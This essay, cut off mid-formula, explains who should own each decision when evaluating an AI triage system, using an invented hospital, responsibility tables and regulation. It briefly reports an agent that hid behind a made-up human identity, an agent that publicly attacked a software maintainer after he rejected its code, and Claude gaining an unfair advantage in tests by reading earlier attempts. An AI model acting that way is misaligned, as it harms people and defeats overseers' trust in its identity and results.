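# Who Is Responsible for What in an AI Evaluation

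## The decisions in an AI evaluation and the people who make them

An AI evaluation is the process of judging whether an AI system is fit for a stated use. It includes testing, which is the best-known part, and the choices made before a test, such as what to measure and how much error to tolerate, and after it, such as whether to release the system and when to withdraw it. Different people make these choices, and they vary in what they know and what they stand to lose.

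Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 written messages from patients each week. About 300 are urgent, such as those reporting a wound that has started to smell or a new pain in the chest. The other 9,700 concern routine matters such as appointments and repeat prescriptions. Nurses have always read the messages in order of arrival. The managers now want a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to sort the messages into urgent and routine so that nurses reach the 300 first. They buy the product from a software company. The company is the developer, which makes the model or product, and the hospital is the deployer, which uses it on its own cases.

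Nine decisions follow, roughly in this order:

| Decision | What someone at the invented hospital has to settle |
|---|---|
| Criteria | What counts as a failure, for example an urgent message that the model marks routine |
| Thresholds | How many such misses a week are tolerable, and how many false alarms |
| Test design | Which messages to test on, how many, and who labels them |
| Independent check | Whether a reviewer who had no part in building the system agrees that the test supports the result |
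| Release | Whether to start, in which departments and with what safeguards |
| Monitoring | What to measure once real patients depend on the system, and who reads the figures |
| Appeals | How a patient gets a human to reconsider the sorting of a message |
| Rollback | When to return to an earlier version, or to nurses reading in order of arrival |
| Re-testing | Which changes to the model or its use make the old results misleading |

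### What each group knows

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes how an organisation can work out what matters in its own setting. It recommends drawing on people who influence the decision to deploy, people who will use the findings, answer for them or be affected by them, and people who gain or lose power depending on which criteria are chosen. At the hospital, this means involving domain experts, affected people, the technical team and a decision-owner.

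The domain experts are the nurses, who are trained in the work the model will do. A nurse knows that a warm, swollen calf may mean a blood clot. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) compared the criteria that experts, lay users and language models wrote for the same tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts based their criteria on facts and aimed to prevent lasting misconceptions. Lay users cared more about presentation and ease of use, and the models produced procedural checks on the immediate task. Neither field is triage, but nurses plausibly have the same advantage as those experts because they can say what a wrong answer would lead to. They are less familiar with AI. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) report on the twelve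 weeks one of them spent in a university team building a chatbot for teaching advice. The experts there struggled to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI, and the repetitive tasks tired them. Nurses are also badly placed to decide how many missed messages the whole hospital can accept, since that depends on staffing and money that they don't see.

Patients know how patients write, and a test that clinicians write from imagination would miss part of the problem. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, with 41 scenarios scripted by physicians. Colloquial language appeared in 59.1% of the real messages and 19.5% of the scripted ones, while the physicians used more abbreviations than the patients did. Affected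 people also notice harms that nobody has chosen to measure. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools by race, ethnicity and sex. When advocates asked why it left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure, according to Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who spoke at the workshop recorded in the US National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). However, a single patient cannot see how often a harm occurs. She may know that her own message waited four days, but not whether that happens to 3 in 300 urgent messages or to 60 in 300.

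The technical team knows how the model behaves when someone changes its instructions, what a given test can detect and what the test costs to run. If the team chooses the measures alone, it may choose whatever is easy to measure. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft warned against this at the National Academies workshop. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) describes developers picking the "best" model by a metric they chose themselves, such as average accuracy. At the invented hospital, a program that marks every message routine would be right 9,700 times in 10,000, an accuracy of 97%, but would miss every urgent patient.

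The decision-owner is the named person with authority to release, restrict or stop the system, in this case the medical director. She knows how much work the night shift can take on and what the hospital loses by waiting. But she probably cannot tell whether the test was sound or whether a particular message was urgent, and she may have only an afternoon to decide. Miranda Bogen, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the workshop that the people making such decisions typically have to act quickly and cannot become experts in everything they are weighing.

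### Doing a task and answering for it

Dividing the work by knowledge does not settle who is accountable for it. A nurse may label 500 test messages, but someone else is responsible for deciding whether the hospital should rely on those labels. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) lists separately the people responsible for deciding to use a system, building and maintaining it, acting on its outputs, monitoring it, governing its data, and stopping it when it does harm. The agency advises government bodies to spread these jobs among several officers where possible, if each is skilled and senior enough.

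Accountability has a more exact meaning in the study of government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. The consequences range from fines to bad publicity. Bovens requires only that they be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

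The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing test results on a website, as the invented hospital might, is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Asking a panel of patients to comment on the criteria beforehand is consultation. Neither obliges anyone to explain a decision afterwards to people who can act on the explanation. The medical director is accountable if, for example, a safety committee of the hospital's board can call her in, ask why she released the system and take away her authority to make that decision.

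Cooper and colleagues take the definition to require specifying who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They would give the people who suffered harm, or their representatives, a place in the forum, so a committee made up only of board members would not meet their standard.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose that a patient of the invented hospital writes that her chest has "felt funny" since Tuesday. The model marks the message routine, and by the time a nurse opens it four days later, the patient has had a heart attack. Everyone involved in the evaluation did their part, but no one is accountable for the whole. The nurses had put chest pain in the criteria, but the message did not mention pain. The software company had built a general product and told customers to test it on their own messages. The hospital's technical staff tested it on the messages they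 had. The medical director released a system that had passed its test.

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this as the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. She observed that companies often produce software with nobody in charge of all the decisions, that separate teams write separate modules, and that programs depend on other people's programs. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, extended the argument to machine learning, where the contributors include those who choose the data, define the task, and train and compare the models. Often they also include people at another company who trained the underlying general model. That company designed its model for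 many uses, while the deployer has one in mind. If the maker left the intended use vague, it may deserve part of the blame for a bad fit, but it is hard to say how much. Involving users in the design can make the problem worse, because everyone else can then blame the users, who may be the people the system harmed.

Some common excuses are weaker than they sound. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true in a large organisation. But if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and then nobody is responsible. Ignorance is also a weak excuse. An executive can be responsible for a mistake even if she did not foresee it, because she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. For example, a medical director who knows that patients write loosely is not excused because nobody warned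 her about the phrase "felt funny".

Even so, Thompson concedes that the harm is often greater than the sum of what each person did wrong, so individual blame can't account for all of it. He proposes appointing particular people to oversee how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, before the next failure. If they neglect that job, everyone will know whom to blame. He admits that this involves more people, though with more precisely defined responsibilities. The overseers also have to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information tends to come from friends inside the organisation.

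Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, doubt that reform of this kind always works. They drew on a literature review and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that, in their view, can make accountability impossible. They found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent operated under a made-up human identity, and the person running it could not be identified. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful and regard tracing harms through pre-trained models as a solvable technical problem.

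The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues hold that effort fails as long as the arrangement of people, system and institutions stays the same, and their view allows for changing that arrangement. A hospital can be identified and contacted, and it has a contract with its supplier. It can also name the person responsible for each decision before anyone runs a test, as some rules already require.

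### Inherent and residual risk

Much of the decision-owner's responsibility is for risk, and the level of risk depends on whether she assesses it before or after new controls are added. The Digital Transformation Agency defines inherent risk as the level with only the standard controls in place. Residual risk is the level that remains once the new controls are working.

Suppose the model at the invented hospital misses one urgent message in ten, or 30 a week. The hospital then has nurses skim the routine pile at the end of each day, and they catch 24 of the 30. The residual risk is six urgent messages a week that wait longer than a day, plus a delay of some hours for the other 24. The model itself hasn't improved, so if the hospital later cuts the evening skim to save money, all 30 will again wait longer than a day, even though the model's test score hasn't changed. Someone with authority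 should sign off on the decision to accept the six long delays that remain with the skim in place.

### Why a score does not settle a release

The 97% program shows how badly a single average can mislead. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating and deploying language models in high-stakes fields, therefore requires a system to meet a threshold on every dimension of quality. It also treats ending the process without a release as a legitimate outcome, and has the team record which thresholds the system missed and why. Somebody still has to choose the thresholds. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) offers its scores as support for decisions, not as a universal release policy; domain experts should review the exact thresholds before any of them can block a deployment.

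Sensible thresholds can still rest on the wrong evidence. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) shows that a test determines the right action, such as release or no release, only if any two systems with the same test results call for the same action. Formally, there must be a rule φ such that D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every candidate system s, where E(s) is the evidence the test records about s and D(s) is the right action. At the invented hospital, two sorters might each catch 285 of the 300 urgent messages. One misses 15 at random, while the 15 that the other misses all come from patients writing in a second language. If the test records only the total, no further statistics on that total can distinguish the two sorters, so someone has to measure something else.

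Mansouri and Arai ran their experiments on toxicology, materials and image data, so their figures do not apply to language models, but their reasoning does. In the toxicology data, they grouped chemical compounds that had identical results on seven laboratory tests. In 97.9% of these groups, the compounds differed on the further test that decided the action. In a simulation, even a benchmark score with zero error determined the right action for only 45.4% of candidates when the unmeasured part was largest.

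The closest real counterpart to the invented hospital is the Medicaid study. Three physicians read each of the 2,000 messages, and the final labels marked 165 of them, or 8.2%, as hazards. Basu and colleagues had set two targets in advance. To work without a physician, a system had to catch at least 80% of the hazards and pass at least 80% of the harmless messages. To work with clinicians reading whatever it flagged, it had to catch at least 80% of the hazards, with no limit on false alarms. No single tool, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no combination of tools met the target for working alone. The best balanced single tool scored about 59% on both measures. Two set-ups met the target for working with clinicians, and the more sensitive of them caught 93.9% of the hazards while flagging 878 of every 1,000 messages.

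Newer models may well do better, but even if one passed, the medical director would have to judge whether using it was better than having nurses read every message in order of arrival. At the error rates of that more sensitive set-up, nurses at the invented hospital would read about 8,700 flagged messages a week, and the system would still miss about 18 of the 300 urgent ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how long the queue is now, how quickly a flagged message gets an answer, and what the nurses would do with the time saved on the 1,300 unflagged messages, none of which is in the test results.

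## Naming an owner for each decision before testing starts

The medical director at the hypothetical hospital will get the figures missing from the test results, such as the length of the current queue, only if someone has the job of collecting them. The hospital should assign that job and all the others before the first test, because once people see a result, they have reasons to prefer one answer. If the sorter catches 270 of the 300 urgent messages and the hospital hasn't yet decided who sets the threshold, whoever most wants to release the sorter can argue that 270 was always going to be enough.

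### A responsibility table

Project managers use a table for this, often called a RACI chart. It has a row for each decision and columns for the people who do the work (responsible), the person who answers for it (accountable), those who give advice beforehand (consulted) and those who hear about it afterwards (informed).

The "answers for it" column should be filled in first, with one person in each cell, because a safety committee can question the head of digital services about a bad test but can't usefully question "the digital team". The people who do the work come next. The advice column is for people who know something the owner doesn't or who will be affected by the result, and they have to hear about the decision before it is made. The advice list should be short, since someone who has to advise on everything will soon stop reading the documents.

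The invented hospital might fill in the table as follows, with a name beside each job title:

| Decision | Does the work | Answers for it | Gives advice beforehand | Hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Senior triage nurses | Chief nurse | Patient panel, technical team | Medical director, software company |
| Thresholds | Chief nurse and head of digital services propose figures | Medical director | Triage nurses, patient panel, finance office | Board's safety committee |
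| Test design | Technical team, with nurses labelling messages | Head of digital services | Chief nurse, software company | Medical director |
| Independent check | A reviewer from another hospital | Head of quality | Technical team, to answer questions | Medical director, board's safety committee |
| Release | Project manager assembles the evidence | Medical director | Chief nurse, head of digital services, reviewer | Nurses, patients, software company |
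| Monitoring | Data analyst | Head of quality | Triage nurses | Medical director, every week |
| Appeals | Duty nurse rereads the message | Patient services manager | Patient panel | The patient, head of quality |
| Rollback | Nurse in charge of the shift switches the sorter off | Chief nurse | Nobody in an emergency; otherwise the technical team | Medical director, software company |
| Re-testing | Technical team | Head of digital services | Chief nurse, software company | Medical director, head of quality |

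Five people are responsible for the nine decisions. The chief nurse can stop the sorter without waiting for the medical director, who can also stop it. Only the medical director can restart it, because restarting too early could harm a patient, while an unnecessary stop just gives the nurses some extra reading.

The columns have no place for the forum that accountability in Bovens's sense needs, so the hospital should write above the table that all five answer to the board's safety committee. The software company's duties don't fit in the columns either. The committee cannot summon the company's employees, so the hospital can only hold the company to a contract, and somebody at the hospital has to answer for what the contract contains. For instance, the head of digital services can hardly own re-testing if the company can change the model without telling him.

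### Whether the named person can act

Someone named in the table may be formally responsible for a decision but lack the authority to intervene, which Nguyen and colleagues call "nominal responsibility". They found it described in only three passages in the literature and three in their interviews. Suppose the software company updates the model on a Friday, and at two on Saturday morning the sorter starts marking chest pain as routine. The chief nurse is responsible for rolling back the update. Whether she owns that decision in practice depends on her authority, time and budget, and on who acts when she is away or has left.

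The chief nurse needs the authority to stop the sorter without asking the company or whoever championed the purchase, and a switch that the night staff can find. She also needs protection from punishment for stopping it. The FCA, which regulates financial firms in the UK, advises that in many cases removing or disciplining a firm's chief risk officer should require a majority of the governing body, including a majority of its non-executive members. A hospital board could give the chief nurse similar protection for decisions about the sorter.

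An owner's available time is harder to check from outside. Australia's federal government told its agencies to appoint a chief AI officer from their existing staff by July 2026. Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026) reports that 56 agencies and other government bodies had done so by 15 June and 113 by 29 June, and that the appointees were to get no extra pay. Organisations can evidently appoint someone within two weeks. Someone who takes on a second role without giving up part of the first is likely to lack time for the work, though these figures don't show whether the new officers do.

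The budget has to cover the staff needed to read messages if the hospital switches off the sorter. If a nurse takes two minutes to read a message, 10,000 messages a week take about 333 hours, the work of roughly nine full-time nurses. If the hospital cut those posts after the sorter arrived, the chief nurse could still switch it off, but messages would pile up unread, so she would probably leave it on.

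A deputy needs the same powers and must be able to use them without first reaching the chief nurse. The owner also needs a successor, because accountability can weaken over time. Nguyen and colleagues describe this happening as developers hand over their work, models drift and people use a system differently. Thirteen of the interview passages they coded concern this, compared with eight in the literature. The hospital can guard against it by requiring a departing owner to hand over to a named person who accepts the job in writing. Until then, the decision should belong to the departing owner's superior, who has a reason to appoint a successor quickly.

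### Named owners in the Australian government

Australia requires named owners for some government uses of AI. Version 2.0 of its policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on 15 December 2025. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025), the policy binds federal bodies called non-corporate Commonwealth entities, with exemptions for defence and intelligence. A use of AI is in scope if, for example, its failure could do more than insignificant harm, it materially influences administrative decisions, or its design involves personal data. An AI system that sorts patient messages would meet at least two of these criteria if such a body ran it.

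The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies twelve months, until 15 December 2026, to designate an accountable owner for every in-scope use and list the owners in a register. Agencies must then share the register with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. It is too early to know whether the owners will prevent any failures.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* makes the owner responsible for assessing the system's impact, monitoring it regularly and repeating the assessment when necessary. The register must give the owner's name and email address, the inherent and residual risk ratings, and whether the use is in discovery, operation or retirement. Because the register includes uses in discovery, an agency can record an owner while a system is still an idea. Owners of high-risk uses must be able to identify and manage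 risks themselves, while other owners may rely on access to people who can.

The minimum register has no field for a deputy or for the person who can stop the system, although agencies may add fields. The Digital Transformation Agency's impact assessment guidance partly fills this gap with a list of separate jobs, which distinguishes the person who starts and stops the system in normal operation from the person who intervenes to prevent harm. However, the guidance states that the list creates no new requirements, so an agency could comply with the policy by entering the same busy official for every AI use.

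The standard makes a single owner answerable for assessment, monitoring and reassessment, while the guidance warns against concentrating roles. The two are compatible if the owner delegates, which the standard allows. The main risk is then that the owner hears only what the delegates choose to report. The guidance partly addresses this by asking agencies to consider what information a decision-maker needs to oversee the AI, and what records to keep of the reasoning behind decisions that require judgement.

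### Risk roles and staffing duties in the EU

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with its AI Act, has a more detailed scheme for companies that build the most advanced models. Commitment 8 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, divides responsibility for systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Whoever has the assurance role tells the board, or another independent body, whether the company is handling risk adequately. The code suggests giving this role to a chief audit executive or head of internal audit, with support from outside reviewers where appropriate.

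The code also requires signatories to give these people staff, money, information and computing power suited to the risk. It lists two signs of a healthy culture: staff can challenge decisions, and they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Each signatory must describe the allocation of roles in a written framework, and confirm that framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about a model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The roles must therefore be written down before release, but not necessarily before the first test.

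None of this would bind the invented hospital, because the chapter covers providers of models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The hospital would have duties as a deployer under the AI Act itself. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union softened it in July 2026, so that providers and deployers must support their staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

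Article 26 is stricter. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which comes close to the conditions for a real owner. But the 2026 amendment postponed this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A message sorter could fall under either date, because Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients and one of the other laws covers medical devices.

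Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So if the hypothetical hospital counts as a public authority and installs the sorter in 2027, the Act might not require it to give anyone the authority to oversee the sorter until August 2030. To have an owner with that authority sooner, the hospital would have to appoint one voluntarily.

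### Central and embedded evaluation teams

An organisation with many AI systems also has to decide whether a central team tests all of them or each product team tests its own.

The case for a central team is that tests fail in ways that only specialists tend to notice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives examples in its January 2026 engineering guidance on evaluating agents. Its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous and that nobody could reproduce certain tasks exactly. The model scored 95% after repairs and with a less restrictive set-up around it. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the records of earlier attempts. Triage nurses would be unlikely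 to discover these problems.

However, a central team is far from the work. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, published an account of a 2025 talk by Ankur Goyal of Braintrust, which sells evaluation software. Goyal argued that the rules for scoring an application define acceptable behaviour, so writing them is part of designing the product. A ready-made scoring rule may in effect be the specification for a different project. Goyal has a commercial interest in product teams building their own tests, but the point holds for the hospital, where a generic measure of "helpfulness" would have little to do with finding urgent messages. But embedded testers assess their own team's work, which is one reason for having an independent check.

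Anthropic tried several arrangements and found it most effective for dedicated evaluation teams to own the core infrastructure while domain experts and product teams write most of the test tasks and run the tests themselves. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks with the help of an AI coding tool. This is one company's account of its own experience, with no figures comparing the arrangements, and Anthropic has far more engineers than a hospital does. The reasoning still applies to a hospital because it depends on what each group knows.

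When teams share the work, some of it can be missed. Suppose the invented hospital changes its rule on fever after surgery, so that 40 of the test messages now have the wrong label. The technical team doesn't know about the new rule, and the nurses assume that the test set belongs to the technical team. The sorter then loses marks for following current practice. Anthropic's guidance stresses that a set of tests needs continuing attention and clear ownership. When teams share the work, the contents need an owner as well as the software. At the hospital, the chief nurse could be responsible for the labels and the head of digital services for everything else in the test.

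### One owner or several

The main argument for a single owner is the problem of many hands. If two people are responsible for monitoring, each can assume the other has read this week's figures. A single owner can also decide faster, which matters when a problem comes up outside working hours.

Some organisations even give one person conflicting roles. In Australian government agencies, chief AI officers promote the technology, while a separate role, the accountable official, covers risk and governance. The government preferred different people for the two roles, but Information Age reports that IP Australia gave both to its deputy director general because it did not want to set the drive for adoption against accountability for risk. The Department of Finance told people who hold both roles to manage the tension between being "both advocate and guardian". Someone whose success depends on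 adoption has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably, and if that person also holds the risk role, no colleague has the job of challenging the interpretation.

Another reason to share ownership is that two owners from different areas probably know more together than either would alone. The Standard for accountability lets agencies split ownership between business and technology areas, and recommends that they involve the technology area and consider sharing accountability with it. Similarly, at the Digital Transformation Agency, each computer system has an owner and each use of AI has an executive sponsor, and the two are "together responsible" for safe implementation and for monitoring. But this arrangement fails when the two disagree, unless they have already agreed who decides.

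The hospital can get most of the benefits of sharing without joint ownership. It can divide the work and the advising, give different decisions to different people, and even require two signatures for a release, provided that one person answers for each decision and everyone knows what happens if a signature is missing. The sorter should stay off by default if either release signature is missing, and one signature should be enough to stop it. The medical director and chief nurse then check each other on release, where a mistake is most dangerous, and neither can block the other from preventing harm.

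### Arrangements in which nobody can answer

All this assumes that someone suitable exists for every row of the table. Nguyen and colleagues deny that this is always true. They compare being accountable to being a company director, a status that depends on an institution's rules as well as a person's abilities. Institutions give the status only to those they expect to be able to perform the role, and some arrangements include no such person.

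Their literature review covered 15 papers, and they drew on 27 interviews: 13 with technical specialists, seven with legal specialists and seven with people who take a combined social and technical view. They had collected the interviews for a broader project, and they warn that the findings may not extend to healthcare. This evidence can show that practitioners meet certain obstacles, but the claim that the obstacles are insurmountable rests on the philosophical argument. Whether or not one accepts that argument, it is useful to know that 20 interview passages, and none in the literature, concerned people who build or run AI systems without knowing or applying the standards for them. The hospital's table will likewise have little effect if the night staff have never seen it.

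The obstacles also vary in difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues think existing measures, such as clearly allocating responsibility, can solve the problem of blurred responsibility within one organisation, so they have no objection to the hospital's table. Other obstacles require new rules, liability laws or incentives, which those who profit from the present arrangement may resist. Accountability is impossible in principle only where every candidate for it lacks the necessary capacities. An AI system lacks them because it cannot experience punishment or remorse. For cases where no candidate has these capacities, they propose making humans liable regardless of fault, or restricting deployment.

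One reply is that if nobody can answer for a decision, the organisation should either change the arrangement or refuse to deploy the system. This works well for the invented hospital. Before buying, it can ask the software company to give notice of every model update and to let customers keep the old version while they test the new one. If the company refuses, nobody at the hospital can properly own re-testing, and the hospital can go to another supplier.

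The reply is weaker if every supplier refuses, perhaps because they all depend on the same large model developer. The hospital is then too small a customer to change the arrangement, and if it turns the system down, patients with urgent problems go on waiting in the ordinary queue. Turning it down may still be right if the queue is short. If the queue is long, the medical director might reasonably accept a system with a gap in its ownership, as long as she records the gap and has nurses read the routine pile as well.

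The reply is weakest where nobody is in a position to refuse. In the OpenClaw incident, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code. More than a week passed before anyone could identify the operator. Only the operator could have declined to run the agent. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability and gives users irrevocable rights, and there is no central way to switch agents off. Requiring people by law to register their agents might have identified the operator sooner, but the law would be hard to enforce for free software that runs on a personal computer. Liability without fault would also be hard to enforce, because a court would still need to know whom to hold liable.

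## How domain experts define what counts as good

The senior triage nurses write the criteria, which are the first row of the invented hospital's table, and the chief nurse answers for them. Nurses decide every day which messages are urgent, mostly without writing down why. To test the sorter, the hospital needs their judgement written down so that other people can apply it to messages the nurses have never seen. Working separately, the senior nurses can label a collection of real messages and note their reasons, then turn those reasons into criteria. Another nurse then tries the criteria on new messages, and the senior nurses revise the wording wherever her labels differ from theirs.

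### Working out what matters in the setting

Before anyone labels a message, the hospital should work out what it needs to know besides urgency. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* sets out a method for this. A team gathers what the organisation knows from interviews, workshops, policies and logs. It groups people's concerns under defined concepts, or "constructs", and links each construct to something observable. Language models can help by summarising the documents, but the team usually has to talk to staff to learn about incentives, time pressure and informal workarounds. The team records the results in a short document called the Context Brief, along with the workflow, the upcoming decisions and any remaining uncertainties.

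In the worked example, a hypothetical rail operator wants software to rank job applicants. Managers ask whether the tool will save time or create rework, which becomes the construct "productivity". They also ask whether it will shift liability to frontline workers, which becomes "accountability". The team then describes how the software might affect decisions. For instance, recruiters short of time may accept the top-ranked candidates without further review. Testing the ranking alone would not show whether this happens, so the evaluation has to include watching recruiters at work.

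The invented hospital has a similar problem, because a nurse who sees "routine" beside a message may read it less carefully. A test on stored messages can measure how often the sorter is wrong, but someone has to observe nurses using it to learn how often they catch its mistakes. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, who devised the method, leave trials in real organisations to future work. They also warn that the method depends on accurate internal documents and on skills that many organisations lack.

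### From judgements to written criteria

Real messages are the best starting point, since physicians' scripted ones differed so much from patients' own in the Medicaid study, but they can be hard to get. In the teaching-chatbot study by Szymanski and colleagues, the university team wanted to record real consultations between teaching experts and lecturers, but gave up because recording might have damaged the trust between them. The team staged a few conversations instead, then had 18 experts type replies to a simulated lecturer, which produced more than 130 dialogues. Those were too few to train the chatbot, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them, but did not have time to evaluate the synthetic ones directly. Each step took the data further from a real consultation. The hospital's task is easier because it already has its patients' messages and mainly needs permission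 to use them and someone to remove the names.

Each nurse then reads the messages alone and marks them urgent or routine, adding a brief explanation where the choice isn't obvious. For a message about a swollen calf, the note "Possible clot, call today" is much more useful to the technical team than "urgent" alone, because it gives a consequence and a deadline. The nurses can use several notes like this to write a criterion, such as "a message is urgent if it describes new swelling, warmth or pain in one calf".

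Drafting criteria with experts takes more explanation than one might expect. The chatbot team first wrote its own criteria from online guides to good practice and found them too generic. It then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who edited the draft, compared their own opinions with scores from a language model that applied the criteria, and tried out the chatbot. Some experts kept forgetting to judge the criteria and thought about what they wanted from the chatbot instead. They also couldn't see how a new wording would change the scores, so they made only minor edits. One expert asked for the criteria in advance, and another wanted to change the wording and see the new scores straight away, both of which the hospital could easily arrange.

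The nurses may also have reservations about the project itself. One of the teaching experts said she was handing over her "tips and tricks" to something that was trying to take her job. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts explicitly whether their contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment. Nurses have a reason to hold back if they suspect the hospital will use their labels to justify cutting jobs, so the chief nurse should tell them beforehand what the labels are for.

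After the workshops, experts began grading the chatbot's answers but found the work too tedious. The developers took over, confident that they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. This is risky in triage, where developers are least likely to recognise the difficult messages. The team's technical lead also said that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, the criterion might be unimportant, and the team would try another. That makes sense for choosing between two models, but if two sorters both catch every message about chest pain, the hospital should still keep the criterion, because the next version may miss some.

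### What experts contribute

Szymanski and colleagues asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for three scenarios in their field. Participants first wrote criteria from the scenario alone, then revised or added to them after reading three answers by language models. Five models went through the same two steps. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the answer to recommend options with less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A language model's criterion was that the answer should include "a detailed assessment" of added sugars. Two graders can get the same result using the dietitian's figures, but they may well disagree about what counts as detailed.

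The dietitians also expected a good answer to include follow-up questions. Before seeing any answers, they wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about such questions, while the lay users and the models wrote none. After seeing answers, both groups of people added criteria about what was missing or wrong, whereas the models mostly described what was already there. One model's criterion required the answer to explain the link between refined grains and glycaemic index, while a dietitian's required it to avoid the term. The models date from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so current ones would probably write better criteria. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether experts' criteria lead to more reliable scores, which is what the hospital most wants to know.

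OpenAI used experts on a far larger scale for HealthBench (2025), a benchmark of conversations about health. The company had 262 physicians write separate criteria for each of 5,000 conversations, with points for what a reply should contain and deductions for what it should not. A language model then graded replies against these criteria. Separate criteria suit open-ended replies because a good answer about a rash has little in common with a good answer about insulin. The invented hospital can use one set of criteria for all messages because its sorter gives only one of two answers.

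### Criteria that shift during grading

People often discover what they want from a model only after seeing bad outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine programmers grade the output of a language model that picked out names from tweets. They found that grading changed the programmers' criteria, which they called criteria drift. Some programmers added criteria after seeing kinds of failure they had not imagined, and some reinterpreted their existing criteria to fit what the model did. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. One programmer twice gave a bad grade to an output he did not think was bad, to stay consistent with his earlier grades.

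One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. Szymanski and colleagues instead recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output, because they worry that people who see the output first will judge it by whatever it happens to contain. But their results also show that reading output is useful, since the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had read some answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2 each.

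The nurses can do both by writing a first version from experience, revising it after looking at cases, and keeping the two versions for comparison. They should be most suspicious of changes that make the test easier to pass. Adding a criterion for a failure they hadn't foreseen makes the test more complete, but relaxing "all" to "most" because the model can't manage "all" lowers the standard to match the model's performance. The nurses should relax a criterion only for a reason that would hold even if the sorter did not exist.

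This is easier for the hospital than it was for the programmers, because patients write their messages whether or not there is a sorter. The nurses can read hundreds of messages and revise the criteria many times without seeing how the sorter marks any of them. When they finish, the chief nurse finalizes the wording. If she changes it after seeing the sorter's results, she should record why, and the nurses should relabel every message the change affects, including those the sorter got right. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever become final, since new outputs keep prompting new ones. The hospital can still use criteria that change, as long as everyone knows which version a score refers to.

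### When two nurses disagree

Suppose that two of the hospital's triage nurses separately label 1,000 messages using the draft criteria. Each marks 30 as urgent, and 24 of these are the same messages:

| | Second nurse: urgent | Second nurse: routine |
|---|---|---|
| First nurse: urgent | 24 | 6 |
| First nurse: routine | 6 | 964 |

The nurses agree on 988 of the 1,000 messages, or 98.8%. Agreement is this high mainly because urgent messages are rare. If the nurses had each picked 30 messages as urgent and none had matched, they would still have agreed on 940 of the 1,000.

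Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance. The formula is κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each nurse applied her labels at random, at her usual rate. Each nurse marks 3% of messages urgent and 97% routine, so by chance they would both choose "urgent" for 0.03 × 0.03 of the messages and "routine" for 0.97 × 0.97. That makes pₑ = 0.0009 + 0.9409 = 0.9418, and

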